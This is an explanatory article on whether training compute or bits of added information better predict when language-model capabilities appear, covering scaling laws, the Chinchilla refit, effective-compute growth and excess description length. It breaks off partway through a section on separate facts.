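# Compute or information: which quantity predicts when AI capabilities appear

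## What it means for a capability to appear

Forecasts about artificial intelligence often give a date by which a language model will pass some exam, write working software or give useful help with a dangerous experiment. A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Forecasters usually rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, because fitted formulas called scaling laws relate that number to how well the model predicts text. Newer research measures how many bits of information someone must add to an already trained model before it reaches a given score on a task. For some tasks the number of bits is very small. Whether this count or training compute better predicts when capabilities appear depends partly on what "appear" means.

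In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested three language models on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. The models had completed only their first training stage, and they solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems. One of them was the larger model in Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. With an addition of 4,358 bits (545 bytes), it solved 72.2%. A script that only runs the unmodified model takes 2,952 bits, which leaves about 1,400 bits for the adaptation itself, the length of one longish English sentence.

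The training timetable that this model's developers published supports more than one date for when the model became able to do school maths.

### How developers train a language model

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model gives every possible next token a probability. Training starts from random parameters and repeatedly adjusts them to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, so this model's first training stage, on 5.5 trillion tokens, took roughly 10²⁴ FLOP.

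This long first stage, pre-training, produces a base model, which continues texts. Given a maths question, a base model may answer it or add a second question, since exam papers and web pages contain lists of questions too. Developers then change the model's behaviour in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they continue training it on worked examples of the responses they want. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, the variant that reasons at length before answering, they used about 2.25 million examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a checker scores them, and training makes the successful kind more likely. This requires a way to recognise a good solution, but nobody has to write one out.

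Either method can change all the parameters, or freeze them and train an adapter, a small set of extra numbers added to the model. The usual kind, LoRA, is typically less than 1% of the model's size.

### Latent, reachable, shown by default

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) puts the whole run of the 32-billion-parameter model at about 56 days. The first stage ended around day 45. A "midtraining" stage on text rich in maths, code and instructions then took a day and a half, and a stage on long documents took one more day, so the base model was finished by about day 47. Post-training took the remaining nine days.

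An ability is *latent* once the weights hold enough that some small addition would bring it out, whether or not anyone has found that addition. School maths was latent in Olmo 3 by day 45 at the latest, since an addition of half a kilobyte brought it out of that day's weights. The weights clearly matter, because the best score Vergara-Browne and colleagues could reach by any of their methods on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with random weights was 1.1%. The ability may have been latent weeks before day 45, but finding out would require running the same experiment on earlier checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). Even then, the date would depend on how small an addition and how high a score we require. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to pick these two numbers, so they report the whole trade-off between them.

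An ability is *reachable* once a person with a known method and a stated budget of bits, examples, hours or money can bring it out. For instance, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), in *Tina*, trained adapters by reinforcement learning on a model of 1.5 billion parameters. Their best model solved 43.33% of the problems in AIME 2024, a hard school maths competition, for $9 of post-training and evaluation. An ability can be latent long before it is reachable, because people have to invent the methods. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of asking a model to "think step by step", which made existing models much better at maths with no further training. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have brought latent capabilities out of models long after release. A measured count of bits is therefore only an upper bound on the bits needed, since there may be a shorter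 addition that nobody has tried. The count also leaves out the work of finding the addition, so an ability that needs few bits may still take a lot of effort to reach.

An ability shows *by default* when the model displays it on an ordinary request, with nothing added. This is harder to date than it sounds, because the result depends on the test. In the developers' own evaluation, the finished Olmo 3 base model scores 80.6% on GSM8K before any post-training. Their figures for the end of the first stage imply an average of about 59% on GSM8K and a close variant of it. The model at that stage scored below 30% in the bare set-up of the opening case, so some of that early failure came from how the testers put the questions.

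Default scores can also fall sharply even when the ability does not change. In one midtraining experiment, Ettinger and colleagues included the special markers that open and close a chat turn, which were absent from the model's pre-training data. The model scored 0 on GSM8K, compared with 49.43 without the markers. It had begun to print the markers in its answers, and the developers attribute the drop mainly to the scoring software failing to parse those answers. When ordinary text replaced the markers, the score was 46.02.

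For Olmo 3 and school maths, the three events happened within eight weeks of each other, and a forecaster could perhaps ignore the difference. They can be much further apart when someone else finds the method after the developer has released the model. A prediction that models "will be able to" do something by 2028 could refer to any of the three. A failed test settles only whether the last has happened because, as CSET points out, evaluations can generally show that a capability is present but not that it is absent.

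### Loss as a code length

Scaling laws predict loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts, and loss has an exact reading in bits. Suppose a sender wants to transmit the correct answer to a receiver who has a copy of the same model. If the model finds eight answers equally likely, the two can number them in binary and the sender transmits three digits. If it finds two answers equally likely, one digit is enough. In general, a correct answer to which the model gave probability *p* costs

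−log₂ *p* bits,

which is 3 bits for *p* = 1/8, 1 bit for *p* = 1/2, and nothing at all if the model was certain and right. The loss is the average of this cost over many tokens or answers: one answer at 1/8 and another at 1/2 give a loss of 2 bits. Many papers use natural logarithms and report nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. A lower loss means that the model would compress the same text into a shorter message.

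A model's loss can improve substantially while its score stays near zero on a benchmark that gives credit only for complete answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model gives each correct token, given the ones before it, a probability of 1/2. The total loss on the answer is 10 bits. Because the probabilities multiply, a model that samples its answers gets the whole thing right about once in 1,024 attempts, or 0.1% of the time. If the probability per token rises to 0.9, the loss drops to about 1.5 bits and the success rate rises to 35%. Researchers call a sudden rise of this sort emergence, and they dispute how much of it comes from the scoring method.

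### Three quantities called information

Writers use "information" to mean the bits in the training data, the bits stored in the weights, or the bits needed to unlock an ability. These quantities differ so much in size that confusing them invalidates any argument. The approximate sizes below are for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at the end of its first training stage.

| Quantity | How to count it | Approximate size |
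| --- | --- | --- |
| Bits in the training data | 5.5 trillion tokens at four bytes each | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ bits (22 terabytes) |
| Bits stored in the weights | 32 billion parameters at 3.6 bits each | 1.2 × 10¹¹ bits (14 gigabytes) |
| Bits needed for 72.2% on GSM8K | Shortest program found, script included | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) |

The size of a dataset is easy to compute but is a poor guide to what a model could learn from it. A record of a million fair coin tosses holds a million bits, but training on it would not help a model predict the next toss. Ordinary text contains many patterns, but also a lot of repetition and many details irrelevant to a given task.

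The relevant figure for the weights is how much information they can retain, which is less than their file size. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style models on random data, which a model can only memorise because it has no patterns to generalise. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range of such estimates at 2 to 4 bits. The largest model in Morris and colleagues' experiments had 1.5 billion parameters, so the 14 gigabytes in the table is an order-of-magnitude extrapolation.

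The amount of information needed to unlock an ability depends on the model, the task, the target score and the method of counting, so a figure means little unless its measure is named. The 4,358 bits are the length of a program. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) instead counts the contents of an adapter. It reports that 26 bytes, trained by reinforcement learning, brought another model to 91% on GSM8K, while supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger for the same performance. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses a third measure, excess description length, which is the number of bits used to encode the training labels while the model learns, minus the number the finished model would need to encode as many new labels.

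The code-length formula helps explain how so few bits can change so much. Suppose a learner has 1,024 equally likely rules for a task, and only one of them gives the answer "yes" to a certain question. A "yes" then has probability 1/1,024, so it has a code length of 10 bits, and if it is correct, only one rule remains. Donoway and colleagues use a similar case to explain how one training example can be enough to bring out a skill. But only the surprising answer provides 10 bits. A "no" would have ruled out just one of the 1,024 rules, and a yes-or-no answer can't provide more than one bit on average.

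### Elicitation and teaching

In that example, the learner already had the right rule among its candidates, and the label only picked it out. Elicitation brings out an ability that is latent in the model, while teaching uses training to add one that the model lacked.

Suppose a shop assigns arbitrary four-digit codes to 1,000 products and keeps the list private. No amount of pre-training on public text could teach a model the codes. Each code takes about 13.3 bits to specify, so teaching a model to recite the list takes about 13,300 bits, however capable the model is. But if the same model can already do a sum, one example may be enough to get it to state the answer as a bare number.

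A model can score near zero at the start whether an ability is latent or missing, and further training can raise the score in either case. Donoway and colleagues therefore measure how much information the improvement took. They argue that the distinction between latent and missing abilities matters for safety because people with few resources may be able to elicit a latent ability, whereas teaching a missing one takes more resources, and the amount is easier to predict. *Bits That Count*, which applies their measure to several families of models, reports that elicitation sometimes needs only one training example.

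### What each quantity is meant to predict

Forecasters can estimate training compute for models that do not exist yet. Through the loss, compute is supposed to predict when an ability will enter the weights, but forecasters usually have to check their predictions against default scores because developers publish those. The information needed is measured on a model that has already been trained, and it is supposed to predict reach, or how little it would take to bring the ability out. A third candidate is the record of past scores, which forecasters extrapolate to predict future scores under similar tests.

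There are four positions on how these fit together:

- On the compute view, abilities arrive as developers increase effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, so that runs from different years can be compared.
- On the information view, the number of bits still missing from a given model is the better guide to what it can be made to do.
- A reconciling view holds that the compute laws work because compute pays for moving usable structure from the data into the weights, so that information explains why compute predicts.
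- On the past-scores view, the scores of earlier models predict the scores of later ones better than either quantity.

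## The case for compute

Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, because they have to buy or rent the chips. Training compute has also grown fairly steadily since 2010, so forecasters can extrapolate it. Within a model family (models of different sizes trained by the same method on the same kind of text), compute determines the loss quite closely. People who hold the compute view therefore project how much compute future models will get, work out the loss from it, and estimate from the loss what the models will be able to do.

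### Dividing a budget between parameters and text

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models today, with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law, meaning that each doubling of a resource multiplied the loss by the same factor. Doubling the parameters, with plenty of text available, lowered the loss by 5%. When they divided compute *C* optimally between parameters and text, the loss was proportional to *C*^−0.050, so ten times the compute lowered it by 11%. This trend spanned eight orders of magnitude of compute, and the shape of the network made little difference. On other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount but fell along with the loss on the training text.

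The same work explains the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. To process a token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations again. A run with *N* parameters and *D* tokens therefore uses about

*C* = 6*ND*.

A fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded from their fits that, with ten times the compute, a developer should use 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded instead that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Developers usually shrink the adjustments to the parameters as a run nears its end, and Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule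 for every run. A model measured partway through a long schedule performs worse than one whose schedule ends at that point, which distorted their comparison between short and long training. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and matched each schedule to the length of the run.

DeepMind then tested the advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla also beat the average prediction of 73 competitive human forecasters, who had expected the best model to score 63.4% in June 2023, over a year after Chinchilla's result.

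Two models trained with the same compute can differ by more than seven points on a benchmark. Compute determines the loss only if developers divide the compute sensibly between model size and training data, which most did not do in 2022.

### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in one formula:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

Here *E* is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because human text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having only *N* parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on only *D* tokens. The five constants come from fitting the formula to the results.

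Hoffmann and colleagues gave sound advice, but the constants they printed were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, and found that the printed formula fitted them badly. This was partly because of rounding. Writing 0.28 for an exponent of 0.2849 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fitting software had also stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, as the original team confirmed. The unrounded constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 20, and both the refit and their other two methods support about 20.

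The last two columns below apply each set of constants to Chinchilla and to a run with ten times its compute. With an equal split, the larger run increases both parameters and tokens by a factor of √10, or about 3.16, to 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens.

| Constants | *E* | *A* | *a* | *B* | *b* | Loss, Chinchilla (nats) | Loss, ten times the compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
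| 2022, as printed | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 1.94 | 1.86 |
| 2022, unrounded | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 1.92 | 1.85 |
| 2024 refit | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | 1.97 | 1.92 |

With the refitted constants, the calculation for Chinchilla is

1.8172 + 482.01/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3478 + 2085.43/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658 = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739 nats per token,

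and for ten times the compute it is

1.8172 + 0.0546 + 0.0493 = 1.9211.

The total loss falls by less than 3%, because over nine-tenths of it is *E*, which no amount of training can remove. The excess loss, the part above *E*, falls by a third. In code length, the larger model saves 0.076 bits per token, or 76 bits over a text of 1,000 tokens. That is a small saving for ten times the compute, but it is an average that includes many tokens both models predict easily and many that neither could predict. Much of the gain may come from a few hard tokens, such as the result of a calculation.

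The same constants show how much a bad split between model size and text raises the loss. They put Gopher's loss at 2.00, so its shortage of text raised the loss by about half as much as a tenfold increase in compute would lower it. Developers today often use more text and a smaller model than the best split calls for, because a small model is cheaper to run. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 saw about 170 tokens per parameter in its first training stage. Chinchilla's constants apply to it only loosely, but they would put its loss 0.01 nats above that of the best split. Compute alone therefore determines the loss fairly well within a wide range of splits.

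### How close the fits come

Leshem Choshen and colleagues at MIT and IBM fitted over 1,000 scaling laws to 485 models from 40 families. According to MIT EECS's *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training*, they concluded that developers can expect an error of about 4% in the predicted loss at best, because runs that differ only in their random starting point vary by about that much. Predictions with errors of up to 20% were still useful for decisions such as choosing a training set-up.

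Four percent of Chinchilla's loss is 0.08 nats, more than the effect of ten times the compute in the example. An error that large would hide the difference between this year's model and next year's. A developer who keeps the method constant may predict more accurately. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI says that shortly after the run began, it predicted GPT-4's final loss "with high accuracy" from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

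The formula could also be improved. *Skaling* (2026) proposes an alternative that combines elements of Kaplan's and Chinchilla's laws. On one full set of runs, Chinchilla's formula explained 99.5% of the variation in loss and the new formula explained 99.8%, with about equal errors in far extrapolation. When the formulas were fitted to only an L-shaped subset of those runs, Chinchilla's extrapolation error was six times the new formula's. The choice of formula therefore matters more to researchers who can do only a few pilot runs.

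Extrapolation gets less certain with distance, whatever the formula. In *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, Zhao and Ren (2026) propose mechanisms behind the exponents and stress that an exponent describes one model family over the range of the fit, and that a change of data or training method can change the curve itself. They also note that if the excess loss falls as *C*^−*p*, halving it takes 2^(1/*p*) times the compute. The refitted Chinchilla constants give *p* ≈ 0.178, so each halving takes about 49 times the compute.

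### When fresh text runs short

The data term in the formula also limits how low the loss can go. At 1.4 trillion tokens it equals 0.075, so even a model with unlimited parameters could not get below a loss of 1.892 without more text. A developer who increased parameters and text equally would get below that figure at about sixty times Chinchilla's compute.

The amount of text needed for training grows with the square root of compute. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, the largest known training run is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If a developer used all of that compute for pre-training, at 20 tokens per parameter, it could train a model with 2 trillion parameters on about 41 trillion tokens. A hundred times the compute would require ten times as much text, or 410 trillion tokens.

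Developers can use the same text more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out what repetition is worth. In one comparison, a model of 8.7 billion parameters went through 44 billion tokens four times, and its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained once on 178 billion fresh tokens. To describe such results, they replaced *D* in Chinchilla's formula with an effective amount of data,

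*D′* = *U* + *U* × *R*\* × (1 − e^(−*R*/*R*\*)),

where *U* is the number of different tokens, *R* is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and *R*\* is a constant that came out at about 15. Four passes (*R* = 3) are worth 3.7 times the original text, nearly as much as four times the fresh text. Sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times. As *R* grows, the exponential vanishes and *D′* approaches 16*U*, so endless repetition can never be worth more than sixteen times the text.

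For the developer with 41 trillion tokens, a hundredfold rise in compute would mean ten passes over the text. Those would be worth 7.8 times the text, a modest shortfall from the ten times that the formula requires. The next hundredfold rise would mean a hundred passes, worth only 16 times the text, so most of the extra compute would be wasted. These are long extrapolations from models with at most 9 billion parameters, and they are optimistic for two reasons. Parameters beyond what suits the amount of fresh text also lose value, faster than repeated tokens do. With very many passes, the loss of some models also began to rise during training, which the formula does not capture.

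Computer code can partly substitute for fresh prose. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing it in could double the effective number of tokens, even when they tested only on natural language. The constant of 15 may depend on how the model learns. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) applies the same formula to diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text, and reports that they benefit more from repeated data than models that learn to predict the next token.

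None of these formulas has a term for data quality. *D* counts tokens, and the constants absorb the effects of what those tokens contain. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a family of models it released that year, shows how much data quality can matter. Meta's fit to its own data gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter, about twice Chinchilla's ratio. Meta attributed the improvement over Llama 2 mainly to better and more varied data, along with greater scale. A quarter of the final mix was maths and reasoning, and another 17% was code.

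One of Meta's experiments suggests that large models depend less on targeted data. At the end of pre-training, Meta added the training problems from GSM8K, a school maths benchmark, and MATH, a harder one. This raised an 8-billion-parameter model's scores by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, but the gains for the 405-billion-parameter model were negligible. The larger model had little room to improve on GSM8K, where the finished version scored 96.8%, but it scored 73.8% on MATH, so the lack of a gain there is stronger evidence. Greater compute apparently gave the large model the skills that the small one gained from targeted data, though the large model had also seen a great deal of maths already.

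### From loss to task score

To forecast a benchmark score, developers add a second curve that converts loss into accuracy. They usually measure the loss on the benchmark's correct answers, because the average loss over all text is a poor measure of performance on any one task. The curve is S-shaped because accuracy starts at the level of guessing and cannot exceed 100%.

Meta used this method to forecast its 405-billion-parameter model's score on ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice test of grade-school science. The team trained small models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP and fitted a line relating compute to the loss on the correct answers. They then fitted the S-curve from loss to accuracy, adding the older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute and so provided data at lower losses. Applying both fits to the large model's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP gave a forecast only slightly below its actual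 score.

This is a good result over a 3,800-fold gap in compute, but ARC Challenge was a fairly easy target. Leading models were already scoring about 96%, and near the top of an S-curve an error in the predicted loss hardly changes the predicted accuracy. On the steep middle part, the same error could move the forecast by many points. The method also needs some models that already score above chance. Without them, the developer can't tell where the rise will begin.

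OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 combined the two steps. It used HumanEval, a set of Python problems with automatic tests. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that succeed, and OpenAI found that the average of −log(pass rate) fell as a power of compute. This quantity behaves like a loss because it is the code length of the event "this attempt succeeds". If extra compute halves it from 10 bits to 5, the pass rate rises from 0.1% to 3%. The next two halvings raise it to 18% and then 42%.

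OpenAI recorded its predictions of GPT-4's performance before training ended, basing them on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and the forecasts for four of the other five were almost as good. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

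OpenAI could fit its law only to problems that every model in the comparison solved at least once in a large number of attempts, because nobody can estimate a pass rate from no successes. The forecast therefore covered abilities that the small models already had in a weak form, which limits its use for predicting new ones. The report adds that some abilities remain hard to predict, and gives the example of Hindsight Neglect, a task on which scores fell as models grew until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Later attempts have had mixed results. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites several papers that document failures to predict scores from loss.

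### From compute to dates

Suppose a two-step forecast puts some ability at a hundred times the compute of today's leading models. To turn that into a date, forecasters need a growth rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the training compute of leading language models grows about 5× a year (90% confidence interval 4× to 6×), doubling every 5.2 months. At 5× a year, a hundredfold rise takes 2.9 years.

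Epoch AI finds that most of the growth in compute since 2010 has come from higher spending, with a smaller contribution from better hardware. This growth might not last. OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the world as a whole, which they can do while other users still hold a large share of the chips. Epoch AI argues that once the leading companies have most of the chips, their growth will depend on how fast the world produces more. The industry already invests close to $1 trillion a year, and the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing at only 2.5× a year.

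Developers also learn to get more from each operation. Effective compute includes this gain, measured relative to a reference year. If a developer in 2026 needs a sixth of the compute that 2025 methods required for the same result, a 10²⁶ FLOP run that year counts as 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 terms.

Estimating that gain is difficult. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. On this scale the best models improve by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They then assumed that

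capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*,

where *k* measures how much compute helps and *b* measures the quality of the training method. To estimate *k*, they looked at three generations of Llama models, since within each generation Meta had varied the compute but kept the method the same. The average was 0.168. Among leading models *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

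Ho and colleagues give a range of 1× to 50×. Most of the uncertainty comes from *k*, which they estimated from twelve models. Llama 1 and Llama 2 imply gains of 5× and 4× a year. Llama 3.1 implies 20×, because compute seems to have helped those models less, so better methods must explain more of the overall progress. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no firm reason to drop it. When they tracked the models with the best methods at each date, even if other models were more capable, their central estimate was 9×, with a range of 3× to 40×.

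Measuring effective compute this way weakens one of the main arguments for the compute view, which is that developers know a run's compute in advance. They know its raw compute, but they can't know its effective compute in the same way, because Ho and colleagues infer *b* from benchmark scores. *b* is the part of the improvement that raw compute does not explain, so it also includes the effect of better training data. A forecast of effective compute is therefore partly an extrapolation of past scores.

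With a gain of 3× a year, the bottom of the second range, effective compute grows at 5 × 3 = 15× a year. With the central estimate of 6× it grows at 30×. The time for a hundredfold rise is ln 100 divided by the logarithm of the growth rate:

| Yearly gain from better algorithms | Years to a hundredfold rise, if training compute grows 5× a year | The same, if it grows 2.5× a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
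| 1× (none) | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| 3× | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 6× | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 50× | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Because growth is exponential, mistakes about how much compute an ability requires shift these dates relatively little. If the true requirement is ten times the forecast, the ability arrives ten months late at 15× a year, and eight months late at 30×. A 10% error in the excess loss that a task demands changes the required compute by a factor of 1.7, which shifts the date by less than three months at either rate. The growth rate matters more. If training compute grows 5× a year, raising the assumed yearly algorithmic gain from 1× to 50× brings a hundredfold rise in effective compute forward by two years, and a ten-thousandfold rise by four.

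## The case for information: counting the bits learned in fine-tuning

Training compute describes how a model was made, so it is only an indirect guide to how far the model is from a particular ability. Two models with the same compute can be at very different distances from it if one was trained on more text about the subject. Measuring the distance requires training the model further on the task and recording how quickly it improves. Donoway and colleagues showed in a theory paper how to convert that record into a number of bits. *Bits That Count*, the empirical companion, applies the measure to real models. Its main finding is that eliciting an ability a model already has takes orders of magnitude fewer bits than teaching it a new one to a comparable level.

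### Sending a fine-tuned model as a list of answers

Suppose Alice has fine-tuned a model on 1,000 questions with their correct answers, or labels, and wants Bob to have the same fine-tuned model. She could send him the weights. For a model of 32 billion parameters at 16 bits each, that is a message of 512 billion bits. But Bob already has the base model and the 1,000 questions, though not the answers. He and Alice have also agreed on every detail of the training procedure, including the order of the examples and the random seeds. Alice then needs to send only the answers, which she can do as follows:

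1. Alice and Bob each run their copy of the model on the first question, and get the same probability for every possible answer.
2. Alice encodes the correct answer with these probabilities. If the model gave it probability *p*, this takes −log₂ *p* bits.
3. Bob decodes the answer, using the same probabilities.
4. Both train their copies on the question and its answer in exactly the same way, so the copies remain identical.
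5. They go on to the next question with the updated model.

By the end, Bob has all the answers and the same model as Alice. If she trained on the examples again, he can repeat those passes without another message. Statisticians call this method prequential coding, short for "predictive sequential". The length of the message is the sum of the model's losses on each example, measured just before it trained on that example. Any log of the first pass through the data contains these losses, so the measurement takes little extra compute.

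The protocol counts only the information that the answers add to what is already in the base model, the questions and the training procedure.

### Subtracting what stays unpredictable

Some of the bits in Alice's message teach the model nothing that it could use again. If every answer ended with the result of a coin toss, each would cost an extra bit however long the training went on. Donoway and colleagues remove this part by subtracting what the final model would need to encode the same number of new answers. The result is the excess description length,

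EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *n* × *L*,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example *i* before the model trains on it, *n* is the number of examples, and *L* is the finished model's average loss on test examples of the same kind. On a chart of the first pass, EDL is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the height of the final test loss.

Two hypothetical models start with a loss of 8 bits per answer on a task, and their loss falls in a straight line to 1 bit, where it stays. The fast learner gets there in 10 examples and the slow learner in 1,000. Both average 4.5 bits per answer on the way down. Encoding the fast learner's 10 training answers takes 10 × 4.5 = 45 bits, and encoding 10 new answers after training would take 10 bits, so its EDL is 35 bits. For the slow learner, the same calculation gives 4,500 − 1,000 = 3,500 bits. (Adding up the losses one example at a time gives slightly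 more, 38.5 and 3,503.5 bits, because each loss is measured before the model learns from that answer.) Comparing only the losses before and after training would show no difference between the two models.

If a learner's loss takes *m* examples to finish falling and training stops after *n* of them, its EDL is 3.5 × *n*²/*m*. Once *n* passes *m*, EDL stays at 3.5 × *m*, because the loss on further examples is no higher than the final model's.

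| Examples | Fast learner: EDL (bits) | EDL per example | Final loss | Slow learner: EDL (bits) | EDL per example | Final loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 35 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.035 | 7.93 |
| 100 | 35 | 0.35 | 1 | 35 | 0.35 | 7.3 |
| 1,000 | 35 | 0.035 | 1 | 3,500 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 35 | 0.0035 | 1 | 3,500 | 0.35 | 1 |

At 100 examples, both learners have an EDL of 35 bits, or 0.35 bits per example, although the fast learner has finished learning and the slow one has barely begun. A single EDL reading doesn't distinguish them, but the slope does, because EDL per example is falling for the fast learner and rising for the slow one. We can also compare their improvement, which is 7 bits per answer for the fast learner and 0.7 for the slow one.

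Donoway and colleagues use these two signs to distinguish elicitation from teaching. In elicitation, EDL per example falls as the dataset grows, and the total is small compared with the improvement. In teaching, EDL per example rises at first, and the total is large. Both signs depend on which dataset sizes the experimenter tests. The fast learner's EDL per example also rises until the tenth example, and the slow learner's falls after the thousandth, so an experimenter who tried only very small or very large datasets could confuse elicitation with teaching. In this simple model, the two differ only in how many examples the descent takes.

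EDL per example equals the average loss during the first pass minus the final loss, so it leaves out the improvement from the starting loss down to that average. By Donoway and colleagues' own decomposition, EDL per example is a lower bound on the total improvement, although they describe EDL as an upper bound on how much training improves the loss. For the fast learner at 100 examples, EDL per example is 0.35 bits, while the total improvement is 7 bits.

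An older measure, surplus description length, subtracts the lowest loss that any model of the same kind could reach, while EDL subtracts the loss this model did reach. For the slow learner at 100 examples, surplus description length is 765 − 100 = 665 bits and EDL is 35 bits. The two measures agree once the model reaches the lowest possible loss. The main practical argument for EDL is that experimenters usually don't know the lowest possible loss.

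### When EDL is zero or negative

EDL averaged over possible datasets cannot be negative if no training step makes the model worse, on average, on new examples, because each term in the sum then compares an intermediate model with a final model that is at least as good. Taking small training steps or stopping before the model starts to overfit usually meets this condition, but large steps or long training on a small dataset can violate it.

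Random labels should give an EDL of zero. Suppose someone assigns one of ten answers at random to each of 100 questions. Alice needs log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits to send each label, or 332 bits in all. These labels don't help predict new ones, so sending another 100 would also take 332 bits. The EDL is the difference between the two totals, which is zero.

This result holds only if the model starts by assigning a probability of one tenth to each of the ten possible answers. If it starts at 8 bits per label and learns only which answers are allowed, EDL counts that improvement, which also holds for new questions. Training must also not make the model overconfident. If the model memorises the training labels and its loss on new questions rises to 5 bits per label, the EDL is 332 − 500 = −168 bits.

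*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses prequential coding for a related measure, but subtracts the final model's loss on the training data. For a model that had memorised all 100 random labels, that loss would be zero and the count would be 332 bits. EDL subtracts the test loss instead, which restricts it to information that generalises to unseen examples.

EDL also depends on the training method. If a lower learning rate doubles the number of examples that the fast learner needs, its EDL rises from 35 to 70 bits, though the final model may be equally good. An inefficient method can therefore make an ability look harder to bring out than it is. Donoway and colleagues defend this dependence because methods differ in how efficiently they use data, and they advise using the same method when comparing models.

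Different base models also need different amounts of information from the same data. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) showed this in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* by counting bits another way. They trained LoRA adapters, compressed them, and looked for the smallest file that kept 90% of the improvement on held-out data. The file sizes for the same three datasets varied between seven base models, and so did the ranking of the datasets by file size. The number of bits one base model needs from a dataset may therefore be a poor guide to how many another model needs.

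### Separate facts, rare cases and answer formats

The earlier example of a shop with 1,000 arbitrary product codes shows how EDL treats a body of separate facts. Suppose each training example is a randomly chosen product with its code, and the test questions cover the same 1,000 products. A code that the model has not yet seen costs 13.3 bits, and one that it has seen costs nothing. For *K* facts worth Δ bits each, Donoway and colleagues derive

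EDL = *K*Δ × [1 − (1 + *u*)e^(−*u*)], where *u* = *n*/*K*.

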